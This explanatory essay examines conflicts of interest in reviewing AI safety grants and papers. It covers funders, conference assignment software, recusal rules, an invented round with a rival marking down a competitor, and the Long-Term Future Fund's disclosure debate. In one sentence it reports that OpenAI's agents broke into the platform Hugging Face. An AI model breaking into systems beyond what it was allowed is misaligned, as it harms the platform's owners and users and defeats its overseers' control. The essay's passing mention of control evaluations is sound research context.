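# Conflicts of interest and reviewer assignment in evaluating AI safety research

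## How AI safety research is judged and what reviewers stand to gain

AI safety research is the study of how to build and run AI systems so that they do not cause serious harm, whether through misuse, through accident or by pursuing goals that nobody gave them. Before a project receives funding or a conference accepts a paper, reviewers read and rate the work. The people who understand it best usually do similar work themselves, so they may have a private stake in the decision, which is anything they personally gain or lose from it. The decision might affect a reviewer's finances, career or personal relationships, or the standing of a rival research agenda. A private stake is a conflict of interest when it could improperly influence the reviewer's judgement, or appear to. The two standard remedies are recusal, in which the reviewer withdraws from the decision and sometimes from the discussion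 too, and disclosure, in which the reviewer tells colleagues or the public about the stake and continues to take part.

### Who decides on proposals

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly distributes the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to The Next Web's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), it is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, roughly half of it to global health charities. Its own staff evaluate the applications. Under its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Staff aimed to answer within two weeks, asked promising applicants for a research plan and a budget, and hoped to decide about two months later. For a small grant, the documents and a short video call would usually be enough.

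That call has closed, and so has a later one on AI governance. When Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on governance ended in January 2026, the organisation announced that its staff would spend less time on that call and more on finding gaps in the field themselves. By September 2026 it had opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new safety initiatives, which offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. This changes the evaluator's position a little, because a grantmaker who has sought out a founder already has some reputation at stake when the proposal arrives.

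The Long-Term Future Fund, a pot of donations whose managers choose the grants, is closing. It started in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety. Other grantmakers have since built large programmes, one of its managers explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Its parent, EA Funds, is replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team and, according to the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* page, launches on 11 August 2026. The old fund's managers intend to give out the remaining balance in one last round in late 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

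The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a group associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, relies on recommenders, who evaluate each round's applications and advise where the money should go. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and runs his own grants programme, announced in the blog's *Open Thread 428* that he would help evaluate a 2026 round with a deadline of 22 April. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender three times, called the process "highly time constrained" in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025). He wrote that he worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied on heuristics. A recommender in that position will lean on what they already know about the applicants, including from friendships and feuds.

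Governments also fund this work. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project with a coalition of other funders, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. The first round drew more than 800 applications. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute shortlisted 101 of them, expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 were funded. The same announcement promised another round for the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. In another UK AISI scheme, for research on protecting critical infrastructure and other societal systems, over 150 external reviewers cut about 300 applications to 82, and an expert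 panel narrowed those to 20.

The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences also took applications until May 2026 for grants that could exceed $5 million, under its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. The website grantmaking.ai ran a $1 million round in July 2026, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Community members could contribute reviews, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*.

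### Who decides on papers

Most AI safety papers go to the big machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where many reviewers also have their own papers under review. Workshops at those conferences take shorter or less finished work after a lighter check. Much alignment research (the part of AI safety that tries to get systems to pursue the goals people intend) appears first on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers vote and comment after publication without being assigned or asked about conflicts of interest.

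The Alignment Journal is a new attempt at a conventional venue for the field's more theoretical work. At launch it was inviting selected authors to submit, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Eight senior editors have authority over all scholarly decisions, including who joins or leaves their board. For most papers, a senior editor recruits and supervises an action editor, who leads the review. The full board handles appeals and contentious cases. Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run operations and defer to the board on scholarship. Seven advisers can see the whole editorial process but do not normally handle papers. An adviser who agrees to act as ombudsman may hear complaints against senior and managing editors, which is meant to ensure that complaints go to someone without a conflict of interest.

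The Journal lists manuscripts under review on its homepage, and researchers can nominate themselves to review one. Self-nomination should attract people who know the subject, and presumably also people who care a lot about the result. Submissions must already be public as preprints that name their authors, so reviewers can easily find out whose work they are reviewing.

### From submission to decision

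When a team sends a large conference a paper on detecting lies by language models, the authors and reviewers first declare their conflicts of interest. Conferences generally count relationships between co-authors, between colleagues, and between supervisors and their students as conflicts. The organisers use these declarations, and any other ties they detect, to build a conflict graph, a network linking reviewers to the submissions in which they have an interest.

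Software then gives each pair of reviewer and paper a similarity score, a number usually from 0 to 1 that estimates how well the reviewer's expertise fits the submission. It compares the text of the submission with the reviewer's own past papers, and the subject areas that the authors chose with those that the reviewer chose. Reviewers also look through the submissions and place bids, which are stated wishes to review, or not to review, a particular one. The organisers fold the bids into the score. NeurIPS in 2016, for instance, used the formula

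similarity = 2^(bid score) × (subject score + text score) / 4

so that one more point of bid score doubled the result. For a pair in the conflict graph, organisers commonly overwrite the score with −1, which keeps the assignment from ever using it.

The usual method then assigns reviewers by finding the set of reviewer–paper pairs with the largest total similarity, while giving every paper its quota of reviewers (typically three to six) and no reviewer more than a fixed load. This calculation does not account for undeclared stakes. Members of a rival team with its own lie detector will rank near the top of the list for the paper they would most like to see fail, because they will have used the same vocabulary in their papers and chosen the same subject areas, and may well bid eagerly to review it.

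Each reviewer writes a report and gives a rating, and the authors can usually reply. The reviewers then read one another's reports and discuss the paper, and any of them can change their rating. A more senior reviewer, often called an area chair, recommends a decision to the programme chairs, who make the final decision. A reviewer with a private stake in the outcome can influence it through the discussion as well as through their own rating, because a confident specialist can persuade less certain colleagues to change theirs.

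Grant programmes follow much the same sequence but do more of it by hand. Where a funder's staff make the decisions, an evaluator can ask someone they know for an opinion, which leaves no score or bid to check later.

### Judging a plan and judging finished work

A reviewer of a paper can examine the finished work, including the proofs, the data and sometimes the code. The Alignment Journal accepts papers on their correctness, the insight they give into intelligent systems and their value to at least some alignment researchers. Reviewers of a proposal have only a forecast of the work to judge. For the Alignment Project, UK AISI's *How to apply* set five criteria: whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team and the resources requested were likely to deliver. Reviewers who have worked with the applicants can judge the team better because they know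 whether the applicants finish what they start, but having worked with them is also a conflict of interest.

AISI also gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to work on their full applications with an expert, called a Research Sponsor. A panel independent of the sponsors then judged the applications. This separation seems wise, because few people could impartially score a proposal they had spent a month improving. Under the same rules, each funder in the coalition could score applications by its own criteria, and some of them are AI companies.

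Mistakes also do more harm when reviewers are judging a plan rather than a finished paper. A team whose plan is rejected may never do the research, whereas a rejected paper can be submitted elsewhere and read as a preprint in the meantime. The reviewer of a plan also sees unpublished ideas that a competitor could use. And funders reject most applicants early, based on little text. The Alignment Project rejected about seven in eight applicants at the expression-of-interest stage, then funded 60 of the 101 it shortlisted. A reviewer's prior opinion of the people or the topic can influence the decision most at that early stage, because the application contains the least information to contradict it.

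### What a reviewer may gain or lose

Affinity covers friendship, family, past collaboration and shared employers. For example, Jake Mendel, who makes technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving, used to be a research scientist at the safety organisation Apollo Research, according to the *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* page from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. If Apollo applied for a grant, Mendel would understand the work unusually well, but he would also be considering a request from former colleagues. His career path is ordinary for the field and implies nothing about how he would handle the case. Funders have rules for such situations.

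A reviewer who competes with an applicant gains when the applicant fails. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist on OpenAI's safety team and an adviser to the Alignment Journal, is founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Astral Codex Ten reports that he wants to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to grow to between 30 and 100 that September. Daniel Murfet, one of the Journal's senior editors, is also a mathematician and heads research at Timaeus, another alignment organisation. A paper from the new institute could therefore come before an editor whose own organisation may want the same recruits and grants. He would have that conflict of interest even if he and Tsimerman were on good terms.

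Outsiders tend to look first for financial stakes. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and the foundation money that he and Tuna give away pays for research into the dangers of systems like Anthropic's. Forbes India's *Change agents* put their holding at an estimated $500 million and reported that the couple moved it into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna said they did this to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The move addresses personal profit, but it does less about the conflict in their philanthropy, since a philanthropic budget that holds AI shares still grows when AI companies do well. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz remain heavily exposed to AI, but gives no accounts to support this. Reviewers who work for AI companies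 or hold shares in them have the same kind of stake more directly.

Commitment to a research agenda is harder to identify, because to the person who has it, it feels like knowing what is important. In its 2025 technical call, Coefficient Giving listed 21 research areas and said they were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It starred its favourites, including control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold if AI systems were trying to get round them. It set a high bar for other topics, including new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people. The evaluators may have been right about which areas were most promising, but an applicant with a new approach had to persuade evaluators whose expertise lay elsewhere, and a conflict-of-interest form focused on co-authors and employers would not have recorded this.

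All of these are more common in a small field, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 30 people can competently judge a topic, each has ties to eight of the others, and four of them write a proposal. If the ties fall at random, each of the other 26 has a (1 − 8/29)⁴, or about 27%, chance of having no tie to any of the four authors, which leaves about seven reviewers. If the topic had 3,000 competent people with eight ties each, about 99% of the candidates would have no tie to the authors. Real ties cluster, so four authors from one office would share many of the same friends, and rather more than seven reviewers might be free. However, some of those reviewers will have applied to the same round.

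The public record shows several overlaps. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at AISI, the institute behind the Alignment Project. He has since co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that does alignment research, and he advises the Alignment Journal. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund supports both the Alignment Project and the Journal, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports the Journal. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called on two outside organisations for analysis. One was Redwood Research, which, as The Next Web noted, had received about $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In a field this closely connected, an ombudsman from the advisory board will have conflicts of interest in some disputes but not others.

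### The example round

An invented grant round, called the example round here, illustrates the problem of rivalry. Six applicants, A to F, each submit one proposal and review two of the others. The funder averages each proposal's two ratings, which are out of 10, and funds the two proposals with the highest means. A and B work on the same topic, as do C and D, and E and F. The similarity between a reviewer and a proposal is 0.9 within a pair and 0.4 otherwise, so the assignment with the largest total similarity gives each proposal one review from its topic partner and one from outside the pair (6 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.4 = 7.8).

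| Proposal | Topic partner | Mean with honest ratings | Mean if A rates B 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | D | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| B | A | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| A | B | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| D | C | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| E | F | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| F | E | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With honest ratings, C and B win the grants. B's mean is 7.5, from an 8 by A and a 7 by E, and A comes third with 7.0. A can't change its own mean, but it supplies one of B's two ratings. If A gives B a 4 instead of its honest 8, B's mean falls to (4 + 7) / 2 = 5.5 and A wins the second grant. The funder then supports a 7.0 proposal instead of a 7.5 one.

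Any rating below 7 from A pushes B's mean under 7.0, so A does not need to go as low as 4. A rating of 6 gives B a mean of 6.5, which is enough, and next to E's 7 it looks as if the two reviewers roughly agree. E also reviews B but has no similar opportunity. To win a grant from fifth place, E would have to overtake three of the four proposals above it, and it reviews only one of them.

B also reviews A and can do the same. If each rates the other four points below its honest rating, A drops to 5.0 and B to 5.5, and the second grant goes to D, which honest reviewers ranked fourth.

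The funder cannot tell from the ratings alone whether a 4 from A is sabotage or the judgment of a specialist who found a flaw that E lacked the background to see. A is the applicant with the most to gain from marking B down, but A is also better placed than E to judge B's work, with a similarity of 0.9 against E's 0.4.

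## The case for excluding reviewers with a conflict of interest

In the example round, the funder cannot tell from the ratings whether A marked B down honestly. A funder can try to avoid this question by excluding reviewers with a conflict of interest. It checks for ties between reviewers and applicants, and a reviewer with a tie to an applicant takes no part in judging that person's application, however fair the reviewer might have been.

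The case for exclusion starts with how hard bias is to observe. The Association for Information Systems (AIS), a society of academics who study how organisations use computing, examined conflicts of interest at its field's journals after some authors criticised how editors handled them. AIS (2026) pointed out that a conflict exists in somebody's mind, so it is hard to measure objectively. Reviewers also struggle to detect it in themselves, because someone who thinks too highly of a friend's proposal will simply believe the proposal is good. But an administrator who knows nothing about the subject can look up whether the two of them published a paper together last year.

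A fixed rule is also easier on the people it excludes. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which runs Britain's public research councils, tells reviewers in its *Declaration of interests* that a conflict does not imply wrongdoing. If the rule requires everyone who has recently worked with an applicant to leave the room, a chair can ask a distinguished colleague to go without suggesting that they would cheat.

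UKRI's other reason is trust, since even the perception of undue influence may damage its reputation. Rejected applicants never hear the discussion, so it helps them to know that the winner's former supervisor was not there. But they may have to trust the funder on this. According to guidance from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, its officials cannot confirm to applicants whether a particular reviewer had a conflict.

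AIS recommended that editors judge each case on its merits rather than apply a mechanical rule, and that they treat a joint publication in the past five years as one indicator among several. That would avoid excluding people over trivial ties, but in a small field the editors will often have ties of their own.

### Which ties count

NIH and UKRI rules on conflicts of interest resemble the 2026 rules of two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. All four treat family and close personal relationships as conflicts. They differ more on working relationships and money.

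| | NIH | UKRI | NeurIPS | ICML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working ties | Same institution; collaboration, joint publication or grant application; letter of support; recent job interview at the applicant's institution | Same organisation; close regular collaboration; letter of support; help with the application | Same affiliation; co-authorship of original research; PhD supervision | Same affiliation; current, frequent or recent collaboration; PhD supervision |
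| Time limit | 3 years; 10 for adviser and trainee | 3 years for supervisors, line managers and group leaders | 3 years for affiliations and co-authors | 3 years for affiliations and recent collaborators |
| Money | Direct benefit, or an indirect interest above $10,000 | More than £5,000 a year from the applicant's organisation, or any shares in a company named in the application | No separate rule | No separate rule |
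| Who declares | Reviewers, before and after the meeting; an official decides | Reviewers must and applicants may; staff decide | Authors, reviewers and chairs, in an online profile | Authors and reviewers, in an online profile |
| What an excluded reviewer may see or say | Nothing: no access to the application, and out of the room for the discussion | No reviewers' comments; may have to leave the room | Cannot see submissions from a shared affiliation | Cannot see submissions from a shared affiliation |

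The time limits are conventions, since it would be hard to show that a friendship formed over a joint paper fades after three years. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language technology, uses five years for co-authors and supervisors, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Declaring A Conflict Of Interest*.

Some exclusion rules also rely on the self-assessment that exclusion is supposed to avoid. UKRI counts a close collaborator as conflicted if the reviewer feels "uncomfortable" or unable to give an unbiased opinion, so the reviewers who worry least about their own bias will declare the fewest conflicts. ICML, which based its text on the 2024 NeurIPS rules, lets people decide what "frequent" collaboration means. NeurIPS now counts every co-author of an original research article from the past three years, which anyone can check. The drawback is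 that a laboratory's report with 100 authors presumably gives each of them a conflict with the other 99. NIH avoids this by exempting papers with very large author lists.

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the official managing an NIH review can determine that a reviewer has a real conflict of interest, even if the reviewer disagrees.

Rules like these would quickly settle some of the overlaps in AI safety. The National Science Foundation's *Potentially Disqualifying Conflicts of Interest* (2024) includes a reviewer's recent former employer. If Coefficient Giving adopted that list, Jake Mendel, who used to work at Apollo Research, would probably need a waiver to evaluate an application from Apollo if he left recently enough. The conference definitions are looser about money. Someone who held shares in Anthropic but had never worked there would not have a conflict under either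 definition when reviewing an Anthropic paper.

In a round with a fixed budget, a reviewer who may not score a friend's application can still help it by marking down the others. The European Commission's *Expert Code of Conduct* (2024), which covers experts who judge EU grants, prevents this for the closest ties. An expert whose spouse or close friend helped to prepare a proposal may not evaluate that proposal or any other competing for the same part of the budget. NIH addresses a similar problem by sending panel members' own applications to a different panel.

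### How software finds conflicts

NeurIPS and ICML collect conflict-of-interest declarations through OpenReview, an online platform for peer review. Each user's profile lists their email addresses, employers, advisers and publications. According to OpenReview's guide *How to Compute Conflicts Between Users*, a program compares the profiles of a paper's authors with that of each potential reviewer and returns any items they share. If there are any, the organisers record a conflict so that the reviewer is not assigned the paper.

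Organisers choose which of these details count and how many years back to look. They can also write their own rule, and OpenReview provides sample code in *How to create your own Conflict Policy*. One loop in the sample should add the web domain of each past employer, but it mistakenly adds the reviewer's last email domain again. Organisers who copied the code unchanged would miss a conflict between two people whose only link was an employer in their career histories. Nobody would notice from the output, because a missed conflict produces the same empty list as no conflict.

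NSF gets its conflict-of-interest data from a spreadsheet that applicants fill in. Indiana University (2025) tells its researchers to list every co-author and collaborator from the past 48 months, however long the list, and editorial board contacts from the past 24. NSF staff then search the spreadsheets when they choose reviewers.

Other venues do more by hand. HotCRP, another conference system, does not confirm every conflict automatically, and its *Chair's guide* instructs chairs to search for the missing ones. AIS found that journal software mostly lacks such checks. For example, the system it examined gives no warning when an editor receives a paper by someone who is currently handling the editor's own paper at the same journal.

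Even a perfect program for detecting conflicts depends on what people enter. NeurIPS threatens authors with rejection and reviewers with sanctions if their profiles are out of date, which should help keep employers and publications current. But if two researchers live together and have never had the same employer or written a paper together, the program will miss the connection unless one of them declares it.

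### Ties and rivalry

A and B in the example round might have none of these ties. They are rivals because they work on the same topic and want the same grant, and NIH advises that working in the same scientific area is generally not a conflict. Peer review would be impossible if it were. NSF, NeurIPS and ICML do not list rivalry as a conflict either. UKRI covers rivalry indirectly, by counting anyone who stands to gain a "professional advantage" from a particular outcome. A competitor who read that clause carefully would have to declare a conflict, but the clause comes last in a long list of more concrete examples.

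A few organisations address rivalry more directly. The Journal of Consumer Research's *Conflict of Interest Policy and Recommended Governance Norms for JCR* (2024) lists rivals alongside co-authors, advisers, family members and friends. Under the Review of Finance's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, the journal uses its invitation letter to ask referees whether the paper competes with their own research or that of their PhD students, colleagues or co-authors, and whether they have a close friendship or conflict with the authors. Accepting the invitation counts as declaring no such problem, and the editor will normally not use a referee who declares one.

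These two policies would treat some AI safety cases differently. Suppose Daniel Murfet received a paper from Jacob Tsimerman's new institute at the Alignment Journal. If he were asked the Review of Finance's question, he might truthfully answer that the paper did not compete with his research or that of his colleagues at Timaeus, because two organisations can compete for recruits and grants while working on different problems. The Journal of Consumer Research's word "rivals" would probably cover him, but the journal does not define it in that list, so he would have to decide for himself.

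How easily a funder can enforce a rule against rival reviewers depends on the kind of rivalry it covers. Competition for the same money is easy to establish, because the funder has all the applications. Cancer Research UK's *Conflicts of interest guidance for committee members and peer reviewers* bars lead applicants from considering applications that directly compete with theirs for funding. The European Commission similarly excludes anyone who would benefit if a competing proposal succeeded or failed.

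Intellectual rivalry leaves no such record. The European Research Council's *Guide for Peer Reviewers to the Synergy Grant call 2026* (2025) requires reviewers to declare any past or present "scientific rivalry or hostility" with the lead researcher, but it makes reviewers themselves responsible for the declaration. Software could flag pairs of researchers whose papers cover the same topics, but similarity scores already measure that overlap, so barring the highest scorers as likely rivals would remove the reviewers the organisers most wanted. A rule like the Review of Finance's may still do some good. It prompts referees to consider conflicts they might not have recognised, and if a referee rejects a paper and publishes a near-identical one a month later, the editor can cite the false declaration.

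Applicants can also ask for rivals to be excluded. The European Research Council lets them name up to four people who should not evaluate their proposal, and it may agree as long as enough qualified experts remain. At NeurIPS, anyone can enter an unlisted conflict that only the programme chairs can see. People could abuse these rules to exclude an honest critic. NeurIPS may reject the papers of authors who falsely declare conflicts to influence who reviews their work, and its ethics committee can investigate a doubtful claim in confidence.

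### Exclusion in the example round

If no applicants have worked together, the conference definitions don't change the assignments in the example round, so A still reviews B. The funder could prevent this while still using applicants as reviewers by treating topic partners as rivals and barring them from reviewing each other. All 12 reviews would then come from outside the pair, with a similarity of 0.4 each, so the total would fall from the best possible 7.8 to 12 × 0.4 = 4.8, a drop of about 38%. The decisions would not necessarily be 38% worse, because similarity only estimates expertise, and we would need evidence of how much better a close reviewer judges.

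The funder also gets less protection in return than it might expect. Suppose A and B review C and D, C and D review E and F, and E and F review A and B. Suppose also that these less expert reviewers, if honest, would give the same means as before. A can no longer affect B's rating, but it now reviews C, the best proposal in the round. If both reviewers think C deserves an 8 but A gives it a 5, C's mean falls to (5 + 8) / 2 = 6.5, and A's 7.0 wins the second grant. If the funder reverses the cycle, so that A and B review E and F, then D reviews A and B and can win a grant by lowering both their means below its own 6.0.

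All six applicants are competing for the same two grants, whatever their topics. A funder that followed NIH, Cancer Research UK or the European Commission would bar all six from reviewing in this round and look for 12 reviews elsewhere. By contrast, the UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026) requires applicants to review up to five of their peers' applications.

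### When the list leaves too few reviewers

Strict conflict-of-interest rules can leave few or no eligible reviewers in a small field. In 2017 NIH convened a panel to review research on ME (also called chronic fatigue syndrome), which few scientists studied. Spotila (2017), in *NIH's management of conflict of interest*, reported that several panel members had published or collaborated with applicants, though some ties were more than three years old, and that one worked at the same institution as an applicant. AI safety's philanthropic funds have faced the same difficulty and disagreed about how much recusal is practical. In the invented field of 30 specialists, random ties left about seven people free to review a proposal with four authors. If the applicants could also veto four reviewers, as the European Research Council allows, three might remain.

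The funder could recruit reviewers from abroad. *Review of Peer Review* (Kolarz, Vingre and colleagues, 2023), a study that UKRI commissioned, includes quotas for foreign assessors among 38 changes that funders can make to the usual process. This should work well when a field's ties are mostly national. In AI safety, a foreign reviewer may still have ties to the applicants, since American AI companies help to fund the UK's Alignment Project.

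Reviewers from adjacent fields are probably a better source. A cryptographer or a statistician could find many of the faults in a safety proposal without a stake in which alignment agenda wins. They would be less able to judge whether the problem was worth solving or whether someone had already solved it. The European Research Council's division of work might help with this. Its panel members act mainly as generalists and make the decisions together, while two to five outside specialists usually send written assessments of each proposal and don't attend the meeting. A few specialists without conflicts can therefore inform many decisions, although the Council excludes conflicted specialists too.

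The last option is to let the recused person supply facts but give no opinion on the proposal. Before leaving, they might tell the panel whether a dataset exists or whether an earlier experiment worked. NIH's rules forbid this, because a reviewer with a conflict may not see or discuss the application at all, and neither UKRI nor the two conferences describe such a role. A rival can also do a lot of damage by choosing which true facts to mention. The panel could reduce that risk by putting specific questions in writing and letting the applicants see the answers.

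Public funders also make exceptions for when nobody else is available. The regulation behind NIH's rules, published on govinfo, lets the agency's director waive recusal for an apparent conflict if the review would otherwise be difficult or impractical and the reviewer's participation would not impair its integrity. The European Commission occasionally lets an expert join the panel meeting on a proposal that involves their own employer. The expert must work in a different and largely autonomous department, staff must document that few qualified people exist, and the other panel members must know about the connection. In a field with few qualified people, staff could end up documenting that shortage for most proposals.

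## The case for keeping informed reviewers and disclosing their ties

Sometimes the person with a conflict of interest is the only one on the panel who understands the proposal. In 2020 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund proposed to keep people with conflicts in most decisions and disclose their ties. Their draft *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*, which they posted for public comment, treated few ties as grounds for recusal because the managers expected to make many of their grants to people they already knew.

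Oliver Habryka, the manager who posted the draft, defended it in the comments. He wrote that for most applications, only one or two managers knew enough about the project and the people to judge it, and those managers were also the most likely to have a conflict. All the managers were part-time, and together they could spend no more than about an hour on each grant. In his experience, recused managers stopped arguing for a grant, which made it much less likely to happen. Their colleagues could take their word that the project was good, but then the votes would mostly reflect trust in the recused managers.

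He also worried that if managers had to withdraw from decisions about people they had worked with, applicants would be worse off for having worked with them, and managers would have a reason to avoid the projects they found most exciting.

His alternative was extra checking. When the only strong supporters of a grant had a mild conflict, the fund would look for more references and outside opinions but still count those supporters' votes. Any colleague who thought the conflict explained the enthusiasm could veto the grant.

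### What the draft required

| Tie to the applicant | What the manager had to do |
|---|---|
| Current romantic or sexual relationship, or one that ended less than a year ago; close family | Recuse |
| Substantial relationship that ended over a year ago; shared home; a partner or very close friend who works for the applicant or gets money from them | Make the tie public, if the manager takes part and the grant goes ahead |
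| Close friendship, at around four hours a month together; joint project with $10,000 at stake or over 50 hours of work; assessing the applicant for another job or grant | Disclose, at least to colleagues |
| Ordinary friendship | Nothing |

This supplemented the Centre for Effective Altruism's draft general policy, which covered jobs and money. Under that policy, managers could not vote for a grant to their current employer or one they had left in the past 12 months, but they could vote against it and answer colleagues' questions neutrally. Allowing votes against a grant makes sense if favouritism is the only worry, but it would also let someone who had left on bad terms vote against their old employer.

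The draft listed rivalry among its non-binding considerations, giving the example of a manager who is building a forecasting platform and receives an application from a competing one. The manager would decide whether to mention the rivalry. Because the fund did not publish rejections, a manager who helped reject a rival's application would never have to disclose the rivalry to the public. Habryka acknowledged that this left "a significant number of decisions without accountability" and said he did not know what else to do.

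### Objections to the draft

Several commenters thought the draft too lax. One argued that recusal loses very little, because the recused manager can still share what they know and the others can still vote for the grant. The commenter added that recusal would force the others to investigate the project themselves. Habryka replied that he had never seen a group manage this well, and that a loosely connected committee would fail to get the information out of the recused manager. Neither side had data on how committees behave. Habryka had experience of this committee, but he was also defending his own right to vote.

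Another commenter objected that outside donors rely on ties being published. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, mainly advised a few rich people who could presumably ask about any grant. The Long-Term Future Fund took money from the public, whose position was more like that of shareholders in a listed company. This objection supports the draft's rules on publication, and Habryka agreed with that much. He preferred to start with disclosure and let donors say whether the disclosed ties made any grants look bad.

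But publishing conflicts can expose private relationships, and some commenters feared that people would not apply if a grant might put an old relationship on the internet. The draft let applicants avoid this by asking for the former partner to withdraw, because the fund did not publish recusals. A commenter suggested the Australian Public Service's approach, in which officials declare a conflict privately to a senior manager, who decides how to handle it and keeps a record in case someone complains. Habryka was wary of adding another board whose members would have even less time than the fund's managers.

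Perhaps the hardest objection to answer is that insiders may favour each other. One commenter wanted unconnected managers to research these applications, partly to avoid giving people already in the community an unfair advantage. The draft's reasoning suggests that this advantage would exist even if every manager were honest, because a friend at the fund can explain why an applicant's odd-sounding project is promising, while a stranger with an equally odd project has to rely on the application form.

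### The later EA Funds policy

EA Funds later moved towards recusal. In the beta version of its internal policy, it asked managers with a conflict to stay out of the discussion and the vote by default, and to remove their own access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could write frankly. Close friendship, which the 2020 draft had treated as a matter for disclosure, now counted as a potential conflict. Managers had to report conflicts to the fund's chair but did not have to say whether the person was a friend or a lover, and the fund did not have to publish anything.

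To preserve the recused person's knowledge, the policy let them give information, and even an opinion, as an outside referee would. NIH forbids this. In one of the policy's examples, a manager is close friends with someone applying for a community-building grant. The manager withdraws, reads the version of the application that the fund sends to referees, and shares their thoughts with the colleague in charge, who passes them on.

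The policy also made an exception for the case that had worried Habryka, in which only someone with a conflict could evaluate a grant. The fund would first try to forward the grant to another good grantmaker. Failing that, it preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict to no evaluation or a much worse one. The policy's example was a technical AI safety applicant who lives with the only person knowledgeable about the research area. The chair and the executive director would discuss the conflict carefully, perhaps involve the trustees, and might then make the grant anyway.

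This was a mixed result for outside donors. The people with the strongest ties would vote less often, but when one of them did vote, donors might never find out.

Habryka's argument against recusal was that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers lacked the time to learn what a recused colleague knew. The argument is weaker for the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, because its full-time staff can spend a day studying the subject, although that won't help if the subject takes years to learn.

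### Open Philanthropy's graded approach

A commenter defended the draft by quoting Open Philanthropy's essay *Hits-based Giving*. A hits-based funder accepts that most of its grants will fail, in the hope that a few will succeed enormously. Open Philanthropy wrote that it did not "put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest". It had deliberately hired people with strong connections in their fields, so some programme officers were friends with the best potential grantees. It admitted that this greatly raised the risk of losing objectivity, but thought avoiding such situations too strictly would be worse.

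Hits-based reasoning is a good argument for taking risks on unproven projects, but it gives no reason to tolerate bias in choosing between them. Suppose a safe grant reliably does good worth twice its cost, while a risky project does good worth 50 times its cost if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. A grantmaker thinks a friend's risky project has a 10% chance of success, but friendship has doubled the estimate and the real chance is 5%. The project is still worth 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 times its cost, so funding it is better than funding the safe grant. Now suppose a stranger has a risky project with an 8% chance of success, worth 4 times its cost. The grantmaker picks the friend's project because 10% is higher than 8%, and loses more than a third of the value the stranger's project would have offered.

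Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* required everyone who investigated grants to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might matter, and to update it at least once a year. The list covered family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and anyone who supported them financially. Lawyers reviewed it and drew up a second list of "material conflicts", each with steps the investigator had to take. The mildest step was to tell the other people who approved the grant. For more serious conflicts, the lawyers could require an independent reviewer or recusal.

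The current Coefficient Giving policy works in much the same way. Its public summary no longer mentions the "material conflicts" list, and the legal team now recommends measures after consulting the leadership, but the possible measures are the same. The policy also discourages staff from sitting on grantees' boards, because a board member owes loyalty to the organisation, and suggests that they attend as observers instead. Jake Mendel would have to list Apollo Research as a past employer, and if Apollo applied, the legal team could recommend anything from a note to his colleagues to recusal.

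One factor they weigh is whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. An investigator in a small field, where fewer people could spot a biased judgment, would therefore be more likely to stay involved than one with an equally close friendship in a larger field. If the funder can find an independent reviewer, adding one is a sensible compromise, because the investigator can still contribute their knowledge while someone else checks the conclusion.

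All this disclosure is internal. According to Habryka's comments on the Long-Term Future Fund draft, Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing most conflicts because doing so was too burdensome. One critic replied that he now trusted Open Philanthropy's work significantly less because he had to assume any decision might be biased.

### The S-process

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an applicant does not need the approval of a whole committee, so recusal does less harm. The fund uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", which Habryka helped to build. This account follows the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and Habryka's explanation in a conversation with Chen.

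Each recommender first estimates, for every application they want to fund, how valuable another dollar would be at each level of funding. These estimates form a marginal utility function, which normally falls as the applicant receives more, because the first $50,000 might pay for a crucial researcher and the fifth $50,000 for a nicer office. The recommenders then discuss the applications and revise their functions.

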